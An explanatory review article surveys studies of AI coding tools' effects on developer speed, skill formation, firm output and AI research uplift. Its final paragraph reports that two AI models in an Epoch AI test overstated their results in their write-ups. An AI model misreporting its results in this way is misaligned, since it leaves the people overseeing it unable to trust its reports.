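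Being a programmer mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Anthropic defines expertise by task, so an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can be an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about the Rust programming language is a beginner.

 

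The ratings are partly circular because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Claude could therefore have rated a user as a novice because the session went badly.

The two explanations can also apply to the same person, since a senior developer working in a new language lacks knowledge just as a novice does. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri et al., 2026) reports that, of 331 Microsoft developers asked what AI let them do, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 37% described work that had been beyond their reach.

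### Programmers on both sides

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said coding agents had been no net help in building nanochat, a small ChatGPT-style system he wrote mostly by hand. But in January 2026 he reported that agents had written about 80% of his code in December, up from about 20% in November. He still watched them closely because they made conceptual mistakes like those of a hasty junior developer, and he noticed his ability to write code by hand starting to fade.

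Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a more extreme case. One engineer supervised Claude as it translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had about 535,000 lines and the port took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day, so the engineer presumably relied more on tests than on reading the code. A port is also unusually easy to check, because its behavior can be compared with the original program's.

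Others put less weight on seniority. According to The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, the programmer Simon Willison thinks the slowdown METR measured mainly reflects the time it takes to learn AI tools. Gergely Orosz, who runs the newsletter, doubts that faster coding matters so much. Dubach quotes him as saying that typing speed "has never been the bottleneck for software development".

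In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 people, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. Experienced developers were the most wary. In Atlassian's 2025 survey, 68% of developers said that AI saved them more than ten hours a week. Such answers are poor evidence of time saved, given the gap METR found between perceived and measured speed.

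### What an hour with AI teaches

If seniors gain because they can judge code, it matters whether juniors who use AI still learn to judge it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, part of an Anthropic research programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in a randomized trial with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

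The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The difference was statistically significant (p=0.01) and largest on debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which was not a significant difference (p=0.39). The two-minute figure may understate the time saved, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task and everyone with AI finished it.

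Shen and Tamkin think people learned from their errors. The median participant hit three errors without AI and one with it, and many of the extra errors involved concepts tested on the quiz.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How participants used AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
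| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and were a little faster. Participants chose their own approach, so this doesn't show that everyone should work this way. Curious or well-prepared people may ask better questions and also do better on quizzes. The 86% figure comes from two people.

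Anthropic describes the participants, who were new to Trio, as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so the result may apply as much to senior developers learning a new tool as to beginners.

### From one session to a career

In the team's last pilot, with 20 people, the AI group also scored lower on the quiz (p=0.003), although in this pilot it was significantly faster. This is some replication, but the same team ran both studies with nearly the same tasks.

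Outside programming, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, a trial in which undergraduates studied a new topic with or without AI. Access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, partly because students spent less time writing and more time looking for information. The gain was still there a week later. Shen and Tamkin had told their participants to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to spend any saved time learning.

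A quiz taken minutes after a task can show that people understood less of what they had just done, but not whether they would catch up after a month of using Trio at work or whether many such sessions would make them weaker programmers. Coding agents could make the effect worse, as Shen and Tamkin expect, because they require even less participation than a chat assistant.

Company data can't easily show how much novices learn, because a junior developer who merges more pull requests may be learning quickly or hardly at all. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage data cover many people but don't measure learning, which controlled studies can measure only on a small scale.

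One way around this is to compare people's practice with their results where AI is banned. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest site, from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to the entrants of two supervised competitions that prohibit AI. The patterns fit the idea that qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practice. Competitive programmers are an unusual group, and they chose for themselves how to use AI, but the data cover years of practice rather than an hour.

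## Whether faster coding yields more software and faster AI research

Microsoft's agent users merged 24% more pull requests, but customers pay for working features, and writing code is only part of making one. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by this factor:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Faster coding shortens only the coding part of a job, so the rest of the work limits the overall speedup. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. If coding is half the job and becomes twice as fast, the job goes 1.33 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

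The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the time spent on the rest of the job. Suppose a ten-hour job has five hours of coding, two of review and three of other work. Halving the coding time cuts the job to 7.5 hours, a speed-up of 1.33. But if the AI's code takes 50% longer to review, the job takes 8.5 hours and the speed-up drops to 1.18. AI could also speed up the other steps, in which case the formula would underestimate the speed-up.

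### More code, but few extra features

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. Their data link code on GitHub to tasks in Jira, a program companies use to list planned work and mark it finished. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they could compare changes at firms that had adopted the tools with changes at firms that had not yet adopted them. This comparison works if the timing was unrelated to how fast a firm was growing anyway. They argue that the timing mostly depended on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, but a firm that rushes to adopt AI may be changing other things too.

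Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of finished Jira issues, meaning tasks whose code had gone live, rose only slightly. That rise was not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%. Whole projects and features showed the same pattern. Chen and Stratton found no sign that issues had become bigger, which would have hidden a real gain. They used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, and the average did not change.

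Review seems to have delayed the extra code. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The August version of the study therefore suggests that code quality may have suffered, at least in code as submitted for review. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, had written of an early version that quality did not seem to be suffering.

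An overall gain of between zero and 12% could still mean that agents make coding itself substantially faster. If coding takes a third of developers' time and agents make it 30% faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall gain of 8%, which is too small for this study to distinguish from zero. The estimate also covers everyone at a firm, including people who ignored the agents, so the effect on adopters may be larger.

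The gap between code and software looks even wider on GitHub. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers there in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows developers' estimated output with autocomplete, with agents that work alongside them, and with agents that run remotely, as a multiple of their output without AI.

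| What the researchers counted | Output with all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps between writing code and releasing it. In their model, the "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human effort, and they estimate it at 0.25. At zero, extra code is useless without more human work, and at any value below one, even unlimited code gives only a limited gain.

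They also checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, less on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms, and a larger share of new apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be bad, or people may not have discovered them yet.

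The drop from row to row of the table is more believable than the figure in any single row. Developers chose when to adopt these tools, as in Microsoft's study of coding agents, so AI may not explain all of their extra output. Demirer and colleagues matched people on their previous activity and checked that the same method showed no false effects for non-AI tools. Even so, they estimate autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, roughly twice the noisy estimate of 18% from Microsoft's randomized trial. They also have no data on software companies build for internal use.

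### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 28 months of records from 802 of the company's developers. The company met the target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

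It is less clear how much of this came from AI. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using it and kept growing as they used it more. After adjusting for changes that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not started yet, give average increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. That is reasonable, but the estimates still vary widely.

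People can also game a public target. The simplest way would be to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. A greater concern is that bug fixes grew faster than new features (2.6 times against 2.1). Without the company's task records, the researchers could not tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

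The gain was similar from ordinary engineers up to principal engineers, and largest for managers, at about 86%. It varied more with the age of the code than with rank. Developers gained 44% in repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain was not statistically significant. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, conjecture that this difference explains most of the disagreement between studies, with gains on new code that shrink or reverse on mature code. The slowdown METR found on decade-old projects is consistent with this. But the newer repositories at this company also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

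The increase put more work on reviewers, because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. It coped mainly by handing review to AI, which reviewed 19% of pull requests before the mandate and 84% by the end. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

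Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little evidence about whether anyone will be able to maintain the code in three years. The company also put no limit on AI spending, and its monthly Claude Code bill per developer rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026. He and his colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. Spotify had a similar experience, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), and the increase in code changes led it to review its quality controls.

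### What the analytics companies measure

Managers often get their numbers from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Faros, GitClear, Uplevel and Jellyfish sell tools for measuring engineering teams, and managers who worry about what AI is doing to their code are more likely to buy them. DORA is a research programme at Google Cloud, which sells AI tools.

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which covers 22,000 developers, reports the most alarming numbers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose by 54%, median review time grew fivefold, and teams merged 31% more pull requests without any review. Developers also finished 66% more "epics", Jira's term for large features or projects.

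Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Since AI use has mostly risen over time, this is close to a before-and-after comparison, and it attributes to AI the effects of layoffs, new products and anything else that changed. Faros also published only the statistically significant results, which makes the whole set look more dramatic. Its 66% figure conflicts with Chen and Stratton's finding of no significant rise in completed epics. They used firms without agents as a comparison group, so their result deserves more weight.

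GitClear's latest study, with GitKraken, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that the study found an 81% rise in duplicated code and a 70% fall in a measure of how often developers reorganise existing code for reuse. These are trends over time, and AI assisted only a quarter of the commits, so AI may not explain all of the change. In January 2026, GitClear also found that heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much lasting code as non-users, but its *AI Research Background* attributes the difference partly to which developers use AI most.

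Uplevel reported in 2024 that developers with Copilot were no faster and introduced 41% more bugs, but that was before coding agents. DORA's most recent survey, from 2025, had nearly 5,000 respondents, and Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises the result as higher throughput, often with lower stability. DORA's 2026 publication is a guide to calculating the return on AI spending. None of these sources can show that AI caused the changes, because nobody randomly assigned the tools.

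### Share of code and speed

AI companies often advertise how much of their code AI writes. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2025 that the share at Google was over 30%. That June he estimated that AI had made Google's engineers about 10% faster. The speedup can be much smaller than the share of code because people still have to instruct the AI and check its work. By April 2026, staff at the company with the doubling target had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-created. Output would have risen tenfold if AI had saved all the labour on 90% of the work.

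OpenAI said in October 2025 that nearly all its engineers used its coding agent, Codex, and that they were merging 70% more pull requests a week. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in a June 2026 talk that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely cause delays any more.

The largest published figure comes from Anthropic, whose contributors each merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued in July 2026 that this implies AI more than doubles a researcher's total effective output.

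Amdahl's law can't explain an eightfold increase in code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, then even instant coding could only double their research output and the amount of code they write. An eightfold increase means either that researchers have found worthwhile uses for much more code per project, or that a lot of the new code has little value.

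Kwa's main argument assumes that the new code is as good, line for line, as the old. His simplest model multiplies code by other work instead of requiring them in fixed proportions:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If AI multiplies code output by 8 and doesn't help with anything else, uplift is 8^β, or about 2.83 when β is one half.

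This estimate barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding has become 23 times faster and now takes 17% of researchers' time, for an uplift of 2.75. If it is 2, coding has become about 5 times faster and takes 83% of their time, for an uplift of 2.91. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and got an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66.

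The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set β to one half because that was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he says he is quite uncertain about it. If researchers spent only a third of their time coding before AI, the uplift is exactly 2.

Kwa also accepts that the extra code may be less valuable than the old code. In METR's first trial, developers' completed pull requests were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as verbose as before, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or build dashboards that nobody needs. Kwa thinks these effects are probably too small to bring uplift below 2, and his central estimate is about 2.5.

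His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it is nearly worthless, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. With that smaller increase, Kwa's formula gives an uplift of only about 1.6.

The GitHub data support Rush's caution. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied lines of code by 17.3 but releases by only 1.3. Public GitHub projects differ from research labs, but these estimates show that code can grow far more than the number of releases.

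### Other estimates of uplift

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent said AI made them 3 times as fast at their tasks. Respondents' median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times across three versions of the question. Speed can increase more than value. For example, someone who builds a dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains much less than a week's worth of value if they would never have spent a week on it.

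Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

Survey results conflict on whether the benefits of AI tools are growing or shrinking. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of developers telling Atlassian that AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026).

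Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex rather than relying on self-reports. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write each merged change without AI, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, the total exceeded 24 hours on 8.2% of these contributor-days, up from 2.0% a year earlier.

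The earlier figure represents two days out of 101, so the size of the rise is uncertain, though the share was also about 1% in the next two quarters. The models' estimates also differed. For a typical change, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

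### Forecasts of automated AI research

A lab's researchers can become much more productive without its research speeding up as much, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic said AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa reconciles this with his own estimate using a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed grows with researcher uplift raised to the power of 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling research speed would take an uplift of about 3.5.

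The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

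The choice of estimate can shift a forecast by months. Suppose a lab needs to make progress that would take 24 months at its pre-AI pace. It would need about 14 months with Kwa's uplift of 2.83, or about 19 with the 1.6 that follows from Rush's objection. Both figures assume constant uplift, but the AI Futures Project expects AI to keep improving, so an error in the starting estimate could compound.

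Speeding up researchers is also different from replacing them. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. Coding agents could therefore be saving researchers a great deal of time while being poor at coming up with ideas, and a count of merged code would not reveal that weakness.
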